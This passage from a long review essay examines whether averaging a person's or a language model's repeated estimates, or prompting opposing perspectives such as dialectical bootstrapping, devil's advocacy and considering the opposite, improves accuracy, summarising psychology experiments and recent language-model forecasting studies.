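As t grows, σ²/t approaches zero but τ² remains. Setting the two expressions equal in that limit gives T = 1 + σ²/τ². In the casino data τ² was about twice σ², so averaging unlimited guesses from one person was about as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.5 people. Estimates of T ranged from 1.46 to 1.57 when van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each player's guesses to remove the effect of learning, and from 1.59 to 2.06 when learning was included. Adding a second person's guess is therefore about as good as adding any number of one's own, and usually better.

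Waiting between guesses did help here. The correlation between a player's two guesses fell from more than 0.8 when made together to about 0.5 when made several weeks apart. The gain from averaging, measured this time against the mean squared error of the two guesses, rose from 16–18% to about 30%. Players chose their own delays and could confer with friends, so some of these changes may have other causes. Even with delays long enough to remove all the temporary correlation, the model implies that averaging unlimited guesses from one person is only as accurate as averaging one guess each from 1.75 to 1.99 people.

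Neither kind of average reduces μ. In 2015 the geometric mean of all 407,622 guesses was still 86% too high. No one told the casino players to disagree with themselves, and such an instruction might change u or μ. The limit of one and a half to two people therefore applies only to ordinary repeated guessing.

The gain from averaging a person's first guess with an ordinary second guess can be so small that it depends on which kind of average is used. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports an informal survey in which 6,942 readers twice estimated a distance of 2,486 km. Their first guesses were typically off by 918 km. Taking the arithmetic mean of each reader's two guesses reduced the error to 916 km, while taking the geometric mean increased it to 940 km. Averaging guesses from two different readers reduced it to 714 km.

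### Assuming that the first guess was wrong

Herzog and Hertwig tested whether opposition does better than a plain second guess. In their 2009 experiment, 101 students in Basel estimated the dates of 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, with ten events from each century between the 16th and the 19th. Nobody knew that a second round would follow. In that round, 50 students saw their first estimates again, along with an instruction in four steps:

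1. Assume that the first estimate is off the mark.
2. Think of a few reasons why, and ask which assumptions could have been wrong.
3. Work out what these new considerations imply, and whether the first estimate was too high or too low.
4. Make a second estimate from this new perspective.

This is the dialectical bootstrapping instruction. The other 51 students made a second estimate without the instruction and without seeing their first one.

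For each question, the researchers computed the percentage by which averaging reduced the error of the first estimate. They took each student's median over the 40 questions, then averaged these medians, leaving out the most extreme. They also paired each first estimate from the instructed group with the first estimates of other students.

| What they averaged with the first estimate | Typical reduction in error | 95% interval |
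|---|---|---|
| The same person's plain second estimate | 0.3% | 0.0 to 0.8% |
| The same person's dialectical estimate | 4.1% | 2.0 to 6.4% |
| Another person's first estimate | 7.1% | 5.0 to 9.4% |

By this measure, a dialectical estimate was worth somewhat more than half as much as another person's opinion. The technique made 36 of the 50 students more accurate and 12 less accurate. The dialectical estimates alone were not reliably more accurate than the first ones, so the benefit came from averaging. A first estimate and another person's estimate fell on opposite sides of the truth in 17.6% of cases, somewhat more often than a first estimate and a dialectical one did.

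The two groups also differed in how they could win an iPod. The chance of winning depended on the better of two estimates in the dialectical group, which rewards bold second guesses, and on a randomly chosen one in the control group. Herzog and Hertwig therefore ran another control group of 50 with the better-of-two rule. Its gain was only 0.7%, which rules out the prize as the explanation. The effect of the instruction still can't be separated from the effect of seeing one's earlier answers, which may by itself have discouraged students from giving the same date again.

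### Repeated answers and the choice of measure

A dispute arose over repeated dates. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, reanalysed the data and found that students gave exactly the same answer twice on 20.2% of questions in the original control group and 0.7% in the dialectical group. When a student repeats an answer, the gain on that question is zero, and enough zeros can make the student's median gain zero. This happened to 29 of the 51 students in the control group and 2 of the 50 in the dialectical group.

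An invented student with five questions shows how this works.

| Question | Error of first estimate (years) | Error of the average (years) | Gain (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| B | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| C | 130 | 110 | 20 |
| D (same answer twice) | 170 | 170 | 0 |
| E | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Median | 130 | 110 | 0 |

The median gain is zero, although the median error has fallen by 20 years. Herzog and Hertwig had used a version of the first measure, the median of the gains. White and Antonakis preferred the second, which compares the median error before and after averaging. By that measure, the error fell by 5.1 years in the dialectical group (from 130.9 to 125.8), the control group (from 130.5 to 125.4) and the additional control group. Of the five measures White and Antonakis tried, the three that took a median of gains favoured the instruction, and the two that compared median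 errors showed no significant difference between the groups.

White and Antonakis concluded that people need no special instruction to benefit from a second guess. In their view, testing such an instruction had shown only that people change their answers when told to.

Herzog and Hertwig (2013) kept their measure in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. They argued that the method is partly meant to overcome people's reluctance to change an opinion, so there is no reason to prefer a measure that is unaffected by repeated answers. They added that their result held when the gains were scaled differently. But they accepted that the advantage of the instruction "depends on the accuracy measure", and said that this did not settle the value of other ways of producing a conflicting estimate.

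The reply is fair about the repeated answers. A student who sticks to a date gains nothing on that question, and an analysis should show it. However, White and Antonakis did not remove those answers, and the typical error still fell equally in all three groups. This evidence gives little reason to prefer the dialectical instruction for reducing overall error. The data are consistent with the instruction producing small improvements on more questions, while uninstructed people change fewer answers but gain more on those they change. With about 50 students per group, the experiment cannot establish that the instruction beats a plain second guess, which is the comparison the fifth premise requires.

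### Deciding which way the first guess erred

In the third step of the dialectical instruction, people consider whether their first estimate was too high or too low. This seems like the most useful step, since a second guess helps only if it moves in the right direction. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) tested this step on its own in nine studies with 8,465 people.

Most participants estimated what percentage of survey respondents had a particular preference or habit, such as preferring cats to dogs. Later they saw their first guess again and had to give a different one. Before doing so, half of them said whether they thought the true figure was higher or lower than their first guess. Because both groups had to change their answers, repeated answers could not distort the comparison.

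In the first five studies, the extra question made second guesses worse. The average of the two guesses beat the first in 47 to 55% of cases without the question and in 46 to 50% with it. This proportion fell in every study, significantly in three. The share of second guesses that moved in the right direction also fell in every study. One of the five used predictions of winning margins in basketball, so the effect isn't limited to percentages. These results measure how often averaging helped but not by how much, so they can't be compared with the reductions in squared error that Vul and Pashler found.

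Gaertig and Simmons attribute the harm to how people choose a direction for their second guess. Someone who simply guesses again tends to move toward the middle of the scale, because an unusually high or low guess is unlikely to be followed by another. This was usually the right direction, since about three-quarters of first guesses in these studies were too far from the middle. Someone who has to choose a direction deliberately may have no idea which is right, because the first guess was already their best. Many participants who had to choose moved further from the middle. In the basketball study, 44% of second guesses were more extreme than the first when people had answered the extra question, compared with 30% when they had not.

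If this explanation is right, the question should help when the true figure is extreme, because first guesses then tend to be too moderate. A sixth study tested this with items such as having tried bungee jumping (5%) and owning a television (95%). On those items, the average beat the first guess in 57.9% of cases with the extra question and 53.1% without it. On moderate items, it did so in 47.9% of cases with the question and 50.9% without it. In a seventh study, asking whether the truth was above or below 50% did not make the average worse, so the harm came from making people judge their own first guess.

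The studies left out the first two steps of the dialectical instruction, so they don't show that the whole instruction is harmful. Considering why a guess could be wrong might well help people work out which way to move it. But people who choose a direction without such reasons often choose the wrong one, and a prompt that only asks for a direction encourages the same mistake.

### Borrowing the view of someone who disagrees

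In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) asked participants to make an estimate and then answer again as a friend with whom they often disagree. Herzog and Hertwig had mentioned a similar result for forecasts of the 2007 Swiss election, where people also predicted the outcome from the perspective of a dissimilar person. The 2022 study was far larger, with 53,086 estimates from 6,425 adults across five preregistered experiments.

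*Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'*, the researchers' own account in Behavioral Scientist, reports that averaging helped more when the second guess came from the disagreeing friend than when people simply guessed again. The researchers also added a control that dialectical bootstrapping had lacked, in which some participants answered as a friend with whom they usually agree. This did no better than an ordinary second guess, so the benefit seemed to come from the disagreement rather than from imagining another person. When asked for the most extreme figure that each character would consider, participants gave the most extreme one for the disagreeing friend, which suggests that the instruction made them rely less on their first guess.

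*Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models*, a commentary later published in *Psychological Science*, argued that the main result was an artefact of the analysis. The original models did not allow the effect of the instruction to vary between questions. Suppose that imagining a dissenter helps on twelve questions and hurts on eight. Tens of thousands of answers will measure those twenty effects precisely, but they provide little evidence about whether the instruction would help on a twenty-first question. An analysis that treats the effect as constant will greatly understate that uncertainty. The pair's 2020 poster, *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, mentions only "over 20 questions". When the commentary's reanalysis let the effect vary, the improvement disappeared.

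*Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports three preregistered experiments with 2,884 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. The break-even rule predicts the pattern in the title, since a second guess has little room to help when the first error is small. The pattern would also help reconcile the two analyses, because an average over a mix of easy and difficult questions can be positive in one analysis and null in another.

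Van de Calseyde and Efendić found that taking a disagreeing perspective backfired when the true answer was near 0 or 100%. When asked what percentage of American adults own a cell phone (95%), people who imagined a disagreeing friend had worse averages than the others. If someone first says 85%, a friend who disagrees strongly would almost have to guess lower, and a second guess of 50% pulls the average down to 67.5%.

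On such questions, Gaertig and Simmons found the reverse, with people's averages improving when they were asked whether they had guessed too high or too low. Choosing a direction tends to push people further toward the end of the scale they already favoured, whereas imagining a dissenter moves them away from their first answer, which near the end of a scale mostly means back toward the middle.

Anyone using these methods has to judge beforehand whether the question is hard and whether the answer is likely to be extreme. People may have some sense of this. White and Antonakis suggest that the Basel students who gave the same date twice partly knew when they could not improve on it. An instruction that requires a different answer prevents people from repeating their first one.

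## Considering the opposite and devil's advocacy in people

Averaging in a second guess can improve an estimate even if the person learns nothing while making that guess. Opposing arguments may also remind people of reasons they had neglected, making a single answer more accurate, or their confidence in it better calibrated, without any averaging. In the error model used earlier, this would reduce c, the error that repeated guessing doesn't reduce. Psychologists have tested this idea on individuals, and management researchers have tested it in groups where someone argues against the plan the others favour.

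### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for support for an answer they already like and disregard whatever contradicts it. In their first experiment, 73 volunteers answered ten two-option general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and gave a probability, from 0.5 to 1, that each answer was right. For ten more questions, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option before answering.

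| Measure | Ordinary answers | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Mean confidence | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 9.1 | 2.8 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 |

The improvements in overconfidence, Brier score and reliability were statistically significant, but the increases in correct answers and resolution were not. Before the exercise, the volunteers' Brier score was 0.246, worse than the 0.233 they would have scored by answering 0.629 every time. After it, their score was 0.209, better than the 0.221 for the equivalent constant forecast.

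Everyone answered the ordinary questions first and spent about three minutes on each later one, so practice or effort might explain the gain. A second experiment, with 200 people, tested both explanations. After choosing an answer, one group wrote a reason supporting it, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference to reliability (0.020 before, 0.018 after), which counts against effort as the explanation. Calibration also did not improve steadily from one set of questions to the next, as it would be expected to if practice were the cause. Writing a contradicting reason improved reliability from 0.015 to 0.009.

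Koriat and his co-authors concluded that only contradicting reasons help, but their figures support this less clearly than the conclusion implies. In the group that wrote one reason of each kind, reliability also improved by 0.006, from 0.012 to 0.006. That improvement was not significant, while the improvement in the group that wrote only a contradicting reason was, but this doesn't establish that the two instructions differ in effect. Better evidence comes from 44 more people, whose calibration did not improve when they wrote a reason for each option before choosing. Koriat and his co-authors also noticed that when people wrote both kinds of reason, the objection often only qualified the supporting reason.

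Many people found it hard to object to their own answers. The researchers dropped 11 of the 66 people in the contradicting group because they had written only or mostly supporting reasons, although the result stayed significant with them included. These 11 failed to keep to their assigned role even though the instruction asked for only one sentence.

People also did not adjust their confidence to the strength of the objections they wrote. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. The researchers suggest that having to write objections lowers confidence in general, while people still use supporting reasons to decide which answers deserve more confidence.

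*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reviews two explanations that fit this pattern. People may choose a value between the competing possibilities, or thinking of alternatives may make them less certain, so they choose a number near the middle. Both could happen even if the objections were weak. Lowering confidence uniformly helps only overconfident people, and it adds little resolution, meaning the ability to distinguish correct judgments from incorrect ones.

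### Considering the opposite

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that two ways of getting people to consider the opposite both reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They ran two experiments with 150 people in all. One tested how people judge new evidence on social issues about which they already have opinions, and the other tested how people check an impression of somebody's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite. For the social issues, this meant asking themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Others received materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

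A likely reason is that people who overlook contrary evidence already feel that they are being fair, so asking them to be fair gives them nothing to change. Asking them to consider the opposite directs them to contrary evidence. But the bias may not be equally common everywhere. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* found that people only rarely moved from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence.

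Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried the technique on 60 German car mechanics and dealers. An experimenter brought in a ten-year-old Opel and told some of the experts he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks, and the others 5,000 marks. He asked whether that price was too high or too low, then asked for the expert's own estimate. Before asking half of the experts for their estimates, he also said a friend thought the price was too low (if it was 2,800 marks) or too high (if it was 5,000), and asked for arguments against the price.

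| Price the experimenter suggested | Mean estimate without counterarguments | Mean estimate after counterarguments |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 | 2,783 |
| Difference | 1,043 | 347 |

Asking experts for counterarguments cut the anchor's influence by two-thirds. Some of that reduction may have been deference to the friend, whom the experimenter mentioned only to these experts. Those who gave more arguments against the high price tended to make lower estimates, but with only 15 people in the group, the correlation of −0.39 could be due to chance.

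The researchers measured how much the anchors influenced the estimates, not how accurate the estimates were. An independent expert had valued the car at 3,300 marks if sold to a dealer and 4,500 if bought from one. Counterarguments brought both groups' averages closer to the first figure but moved the high-anchor group's average further from the second. They removed much of the disagreement that the anchors had caused but hardly changed the experts' average across both anchors, which was about 3,040 marks without counterarguments and 2,960 with them.

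In a second study, 31 students estimated two political probabilities, including the chance that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election. They first compared each probability with an anchor of 20% or 80%, which the researchers described as randomly chosen. Students then listed three arguments for the event, three against it, or none. Arguments for the event raised estimates and arguments against it lowered them, whichever anchor a student had seen, and the effect of the anchor did not significantly change.

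The arguments thus had their own effect on the estimates and did not specifically undo the anchor. That effect can be too large. Without arguments, the average estimate was 0.37 standard deviations above the mean after the high anchor and 0.39 below it after the low one. Students who argued against the high anchor averaged 0.26 below the mean, and those who argued against the low anchor averaged 0.12 above it. These figures are rough because each group had about ten students, but the reversal illustrates a warning that Mussweiler and colleagues give in a note. They warn that considering the opposite can distort an accurate judgment if judges correct for an influence that does not exist.

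Effects elsewhere have been modest. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high past rating were less willing to use a supplier again after considering the opposite (68.2% against 73.5%). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation and significant only in a one-sided test. Their ratings of the supplier's service did not change significantly.

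### When ten counterarguments are worse than two

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing ten reasons for the opposite outcome helped people less than listing two. If neglected reasons were the problem, ten should have helped more. The study examined hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning how it turned out. Students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and were told that either the British or the Gurkhas had won. Each student then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

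In the first experiment, 56 students judged how likely the alternative outcome had been. In the second, 79 students gave the probability they would have assigned to the reported outcome if they had not known it. The table shows both sets of answers as the probability of the reported outcome. Students who did not learn who had won estimated one side's chances.

| What students knew and did | First experiment | Second experiment |
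|---|---|---|
| Did not know the outcome | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Knew it, listed nothing | Not tested | 58.2% |
| Knew it, listed two alternatives | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Knew it, had to list ten alternatives | 75.9% | 68.0% |

Sanna and colleagues argue that the task backfired because it was hard, and that students who struggled to imagine a Gurkha victory concluded there were few ways it could have happened. In the first experiment, students asked to list ten alternatives averaged only 6.7. In the second, they averaged 8.8 but rated the task's difficulty at a median of 6 out of 7, compared with 3 for listing two.

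The later items on a long list might also be weaker, and a few bad arguments can make a case look poor. A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, helps separate these explanations. Participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have gone differently. The long list increased hindsight bias, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend reversed. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles while considering alternatives also increased the bias, apparently because it made thinking feel difficult. That result deserves more caution because experiments with posed facial expressions have replicated poorly.

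The evidence that listing ten counterarguments does harm is stronger than the evidence that listing two helps. In the second experiment, students who listed two alternatives rated the reported outcome 54.3% likely, which did not differ significantly from the 58.2% rating by students who listed none.

Koriat's volunteers may have escaped the backfire because they were asked for every reason they could find and could stop when they ran out. They listed about three reasons per question. The students had to fill a large quota, and they found it about equally hard whichever side they had to imagine winning, so their difficulty was poor evidence about the war. Difficulty can be real evidence in other cases. If an expert searches hard for a flaw in a plan and finds none, the plan is probably better than it looked.

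### Assigned and sincere dissent in groups

Research on business strategy usually compares three ways of advising a decision-maker. In the expert approach, the decision-maker reads one plan and the analysis behind it. Devil's advocacy adds a critique of that plan, while dialectical inquiry adds a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. Richard Cosier, who reviewed both techniques, considers the need for a specific alternative the fundamental difference between them, and suggests that a critique may provide the benefits without one.

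*Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* noted that results conflicted, then added another comparison. In 1990 the management researcher Charles Schwenk statistically pooled the experiments in a meta-analysis. Devil's advocacy did better than the expert approach, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was inconclusive. But a later paper by Joseph Valacich and Schwenk, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describes past research as showing that both techniques improve group performance. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, reports an experiment with 25 groups in which devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, though the groups took longer to produce their plans.

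A group that receives a critique of an expert's plan has more analysis to work with than a group that reads only the plan, just as a debate provides more analysis than a single answer. To isolate the effect of opposition, a study would need a comparison group that receives a second analysis as long as the critique but that doesn't oppose the plan.

Psychologists have also studied whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case. They believed the arguments they read came from other people, but the experimenters had prepared them all. Two of the supposed others shared the participant's preference for a low award. In some versions, another argued for a high award and was presented either as sincere or as playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's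 request, with the same arguments in both cases. The thoughts participants wrote down afterward showed that the assigned dissent had mainly prompted them to bolster their initial view.

Participants may simply have wondered what the advocate really believed. To test this, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, used three kinds of advocate: some were known to agree with the assigned position, some were known to disagree with it, and some had unknown opinions. This time they measured the quantity and quality of participants' solutions. A sincere dissenter was more effective than any of the three kinds of advocate.

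Listeners have one rational reason to discount an assigned objection. Suppose a colleague sincerely objects to 60% of bad plans and 20% of good ones. Their objection alone triples the odds that a plan is bad. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so listeners can learn only from the content of the objection.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because advocates known to believe their assigned position were also less effective than sincere dissenters. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a Behavioral Scientist interview about this research, offers the explanation that nobody can really argue with a person who is pretending. A sincere dissenter can answer back, change their mind or refuse to, so the others have to think about what would persuade the dissenter. Sincere dissenters also risk unpopularity by speaking against the majority, unlike assigned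 critics. A group that has listened to its assigned critic may also feel it has already addressed the opposing view, and become more confident in its plan.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared genuine dissent with devil's advocacy in 2002, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially favoured the same option, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each type used devil's advocacy. The researchers recorded whether each group, when choosing further information to read, mostly picked items that supported its preference. Genuine dissent reduced this bias more than devil's advocacy did, partly because it made groups less confident.

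Role-playing also affects the person who does it. In *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001), people who argued against their own opinion persuaded themselves more when the position had minority support than when it had majority support. The number and nature of their arguments did not differ, so the level of support changed how much similar arguments persuaded them.

These group experiments measured participants' thoughts, their solutions and what they chose to read. All of these might lead to more accurate judgments, but a group can generate many ideas and still settle on a wrong one.

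### Red teams and competing hypotheses

Governments and armies have set up dedicated groups to practice devil's advocacy. A red team attacks a plan or an assessment, often by reasoning as an adversary would. The name comes from Cold War exercises in which red stood for the Soviet side. Israeli military intelligence set up an office to argue against prevailing assessments after it failed to foresee the 1973 war, and the CIA created its Red Cell after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Such teams look for unstated assumptions, describe how a plan might fail, or write a memo from an opponent's point of view. They often aim to widen the range of possibilities rather than to give a probability, so their accuracy is hard to score.

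Sincere critics can mislead as well. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, reassess Soviet strategic forces using the agency's evidence. Its members, led by the historian Richard Pipes, believed that official estimates understated the Soviet threat. Some of their own estimates, such as how many Backfire bombers the Soviets would have, later proved much too high.

In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method devised by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, a single analyst challenges every explanation in turn. The analyst lists the plausible hypotheses and the available evidence, then fills in a table marking each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The analyst prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, however much evidence seems to support another. This should prevent the analyst from collecting support for a favourite.

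The table can also lose information. Suppose a report would appear with probability 0.9 if the first hypothesis were true and 0.3 if the second were. An analyst could reasonably mark it as consistent with both, although it triples the odds of the first hypothesis over the second. Two such independent reports multiply those odds by nine, but the hypotheses remain tied in the table.

In 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task for which the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities. They also examined the analysts' written working. Those trained in the method did not follow all of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias (favouring information that fits an existing belief) was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate.

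In a 2018 companion paper, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts who used the method, a structured form of opposition, were slightly less accurate than those who did not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to one, and then averaging across analysts, cut the mean absolute error by 61%. The task was artificial and the sample small, so the method may still help with messier evidence.

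### What could carry over to a language model

A language model could plausibly neglect contrary reasons, as people do, and considering the opposite could plausibly help. Once the model has written an answer, that answer becomes part of the input for the text that follows, as does any objection written before the final answer. Neither step depends on human memory or feeling. A number in the prompt could anchor the answer in a similar way. The human results suggest a stricter test than whether confidence falls after an objection. If the objections supply information, confidence should fall more on wrong answers than on right ones, and resolution should rise.

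The backfire from listing many objections is less likely to transfer to models, because it seems to depend on how hard the objections feel to find. A model can write ten fluent objections to a correct answer almost as easily as two. The greater danger may be the opposite effect, in which many weak objections lower confidence that was justified.

Much of the advantage of sincere dissent depends on human social life. A model instance playing the critic does not risk its standing with colleagues, and nobody needs to win it over. There is still a rational reason to discount its objections, because a critic prompted to object will do so whether the answer is right or wrong. A model that reads the exchange may also have learned from human writing to take devil's advocates less seriously. Experimenters could test this by labeling identical arguments as either sincere or assigned, as in the compensation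 study. Models do conform to majorities of other models, as the section on debate discusses.

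## Several estimates from one language model

A person who guesses twice remembers the first guess, which is one reason the second adds so little. A language model has no record of its earlier answers in a new conversation, so its repeated answers are closer to independent, and they are easy to collect. An instruction to oppose its own answer therefore has to improve on these repeated answers, which are a stronger baseline than the one psychologists used.

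### Asking the same question many times

In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models three sets of estimation questions. Fifteen questions asked how many marbles, sweets or coins fit into containers such as a measuring cup. Another 15 asked about events in 2024, such as how many vehicles Ford would sell in a quarter, and 51 asked for Kamala Harris's share of the vote in each US state and Washington, D.C. The researchers drew 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and compared ways of combining them. The table gives average errors on the container questions, as multiples of the true value.

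| Who answered | Median | Most common answer | Mean | One greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | Not applicable |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 4.80 | 2.80 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,588 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median was the best or equal best method in all three sets, probably because one absurd answer can distort a mean much more than a median. However, the researchers found no consistent link between the median's advantage and the skewness or variance of the answers. A method can outperform the others and still give poor estimates. GPT-4's median had an error of 1.00, the same as a model would get by answering zero every time.

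Sampling also did not remove shared errors, as the algebra predicts. The median forecasts for the US election leaned toward the Democrats. On the 2025 German election, the models did worse and taking the median helped less consistently.

Newer models also benefit from pooling estimates. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) reports results from 960 prompts run on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Pooling answers, within one model or across all three, cut the average percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. The models also tended to give wider confidence intervals when their estimates were further off (correlations of 0.24 to 0.57). The study used only eight tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

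### Ten forecasts and a supervisor

For probabilities, the most detailed evidence comes from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs a model ten times on each question. Each run searches the news separately and gives a probability. The researchers tried several ways of combining the ten forecasts on questions about future events from ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

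| Method | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| One run chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| A supervisor searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, pushed away from 0.5 by a fixed formula | 0.1076 |

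By the ambiguity decomposition, the gain of 0.0042 between the first two rows equals the ten forecasts' average squared distance from their group's mean, so a typical forecast was about 0.065 from that mean. If the runs are independent apart from their shared error, averaging n runs achieves a fraction 1 − 1/n of the largest possible gain. Ten runs achieve 90% of it, and unlimited runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. On 1,610 betting-market questions, the score fell sharply between one run and five, then only modestly up to fifteen, which fits this pattern.

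Two of the methods that used a model to combine the ten forecasts did worse than taking their mean. Alur and colleagues read the model's reasoning and found that it gave too much weight to outliers. The fourth premise, that whoever combines the views keeps the information in them, failed here.

The successful supervisor first lists the points on which the ten runs disagree, such as how often similar events have happened, and searches for facts that could settle them. It then writes a new forecast and rates its confidence that the change is in the right direction. The system uses the new forecast only if that confidence is high, and otherwise keeps the mean. Unlike the model that only reads the forecasts, this supervisor has new evidence and the option of keeping the mean, and the scores cannot separate the effects of these two advantages. Nobody assigned the runs opposing sides, so the disagreements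 that guided its searches were accidental.

The fixed formula, a form of Platt scaling, improved the mean more than the supervisor did. The model's probabilities were often too close to 0.5, such as 0.6 when 0.85 would have been justified, and the formula corrected this by moving them toward 0 or 1. An instruction to consider the other side could easily make such a model's forecasts worse by pulling them even closer to 0.5.

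Pooling also helped a later model, GPT-5.1. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave it a news search and 1,587 ForecastBench questions. Averaging ten runs of each question lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, from 0.152 to about 0.142. Platt scaling worsened the score by 1.7% this time, so it does not help every forecaster.

The researchers got a larger gain by varying the question. For each original question, another model wrote related ones about the opposite event, alternative outcomes, and stronger or weaker versions of the event (such as a candidate winning by at least 1% or at least 5%). GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. A smaller model, trained on past outcomes, then read the forecasts with their reasoning and revised them together, which lowered the Brier score by 9.3%.

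Asking about the opposite event is a mild form of considering the other side, since looking for reasons why something will not happen may turn up different evidence. But most of the gain depended on how the forecasts were combined. Without the written reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7%, and using an untrained model to reconcile the forecasts made the score 4.0% worse.

### The missing test of dialectical bootstrapping

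No published study appears to have tested dialectical bootstrapping on a language model. The closest work, *Could you be wrong* (2025), proposes a self-questioning prompt to reduce bias in models' answers, not to average two estimates.

Such a test would be easy to run. It needs four pairs of estimates for every question. In one pair, the estimates come from separate conversations. In the other three, the model sees its first estimate and then receives either the dialectical instruction, a plain request to estimate again, or a reworded request of the same length. The plain and reworded requests are needed because showing a model its first answer changes the second one whether or not the prompt asks for opposition. The preregistered analysis in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) would suit this comparison because it subtracts the control prompt's Brier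 score from each experimental prompt's score on the same question with the same model, so that differences in difficulty cancel.

Until someone does this, the evidence on having one model take opposing perspectives comes from related techniques: asking for several estimates at once, pushing the model's confidence up and down, and asking it to judge competing answers.

### Five estimates in one reply

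A user can ask for five estimates in one conversation instead of opening five. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model had to give five estimates and assign each a weight for how likely it was, with the weights adding up to 1.

One question described Tomasz, a keen hiker who keeps a notebook of birds, and asked how likely it was that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for a single number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. The weighted mean is 1.925%, almost the same as the single estimate.

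Jhang preregistered 45 tests of bias and of differences between the two formats, and confirmed a direction in 11 of them. At least six of those 11 concerned biases in ordinary single answers, so the count is little evidence of whether asking for five estimates helps. Only one effect clearly exceeded the minimum size Jhang had set in advance as important, and it was harmful. In that test, the prompt told the model that an event had happened and then asked for its probability. The five-estimate answers of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, were about 10.7 percentage points further from 100% than its single answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5's five-estimate answers were 4.2 points closer to 100% than its single answers. Asking for five values may encourage some models to express doubt even when the prompt has already stated the outcome.

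A follow-up tested the weights separately, using four models and two kinds of problem with exact answers. One kind required updating a probability based on evidence, and the other required combining the success rates of two groups. The errors are in percentage points.

| What the prompt requested | Updating a probability | Combining two rates |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| A worked calculation, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
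| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

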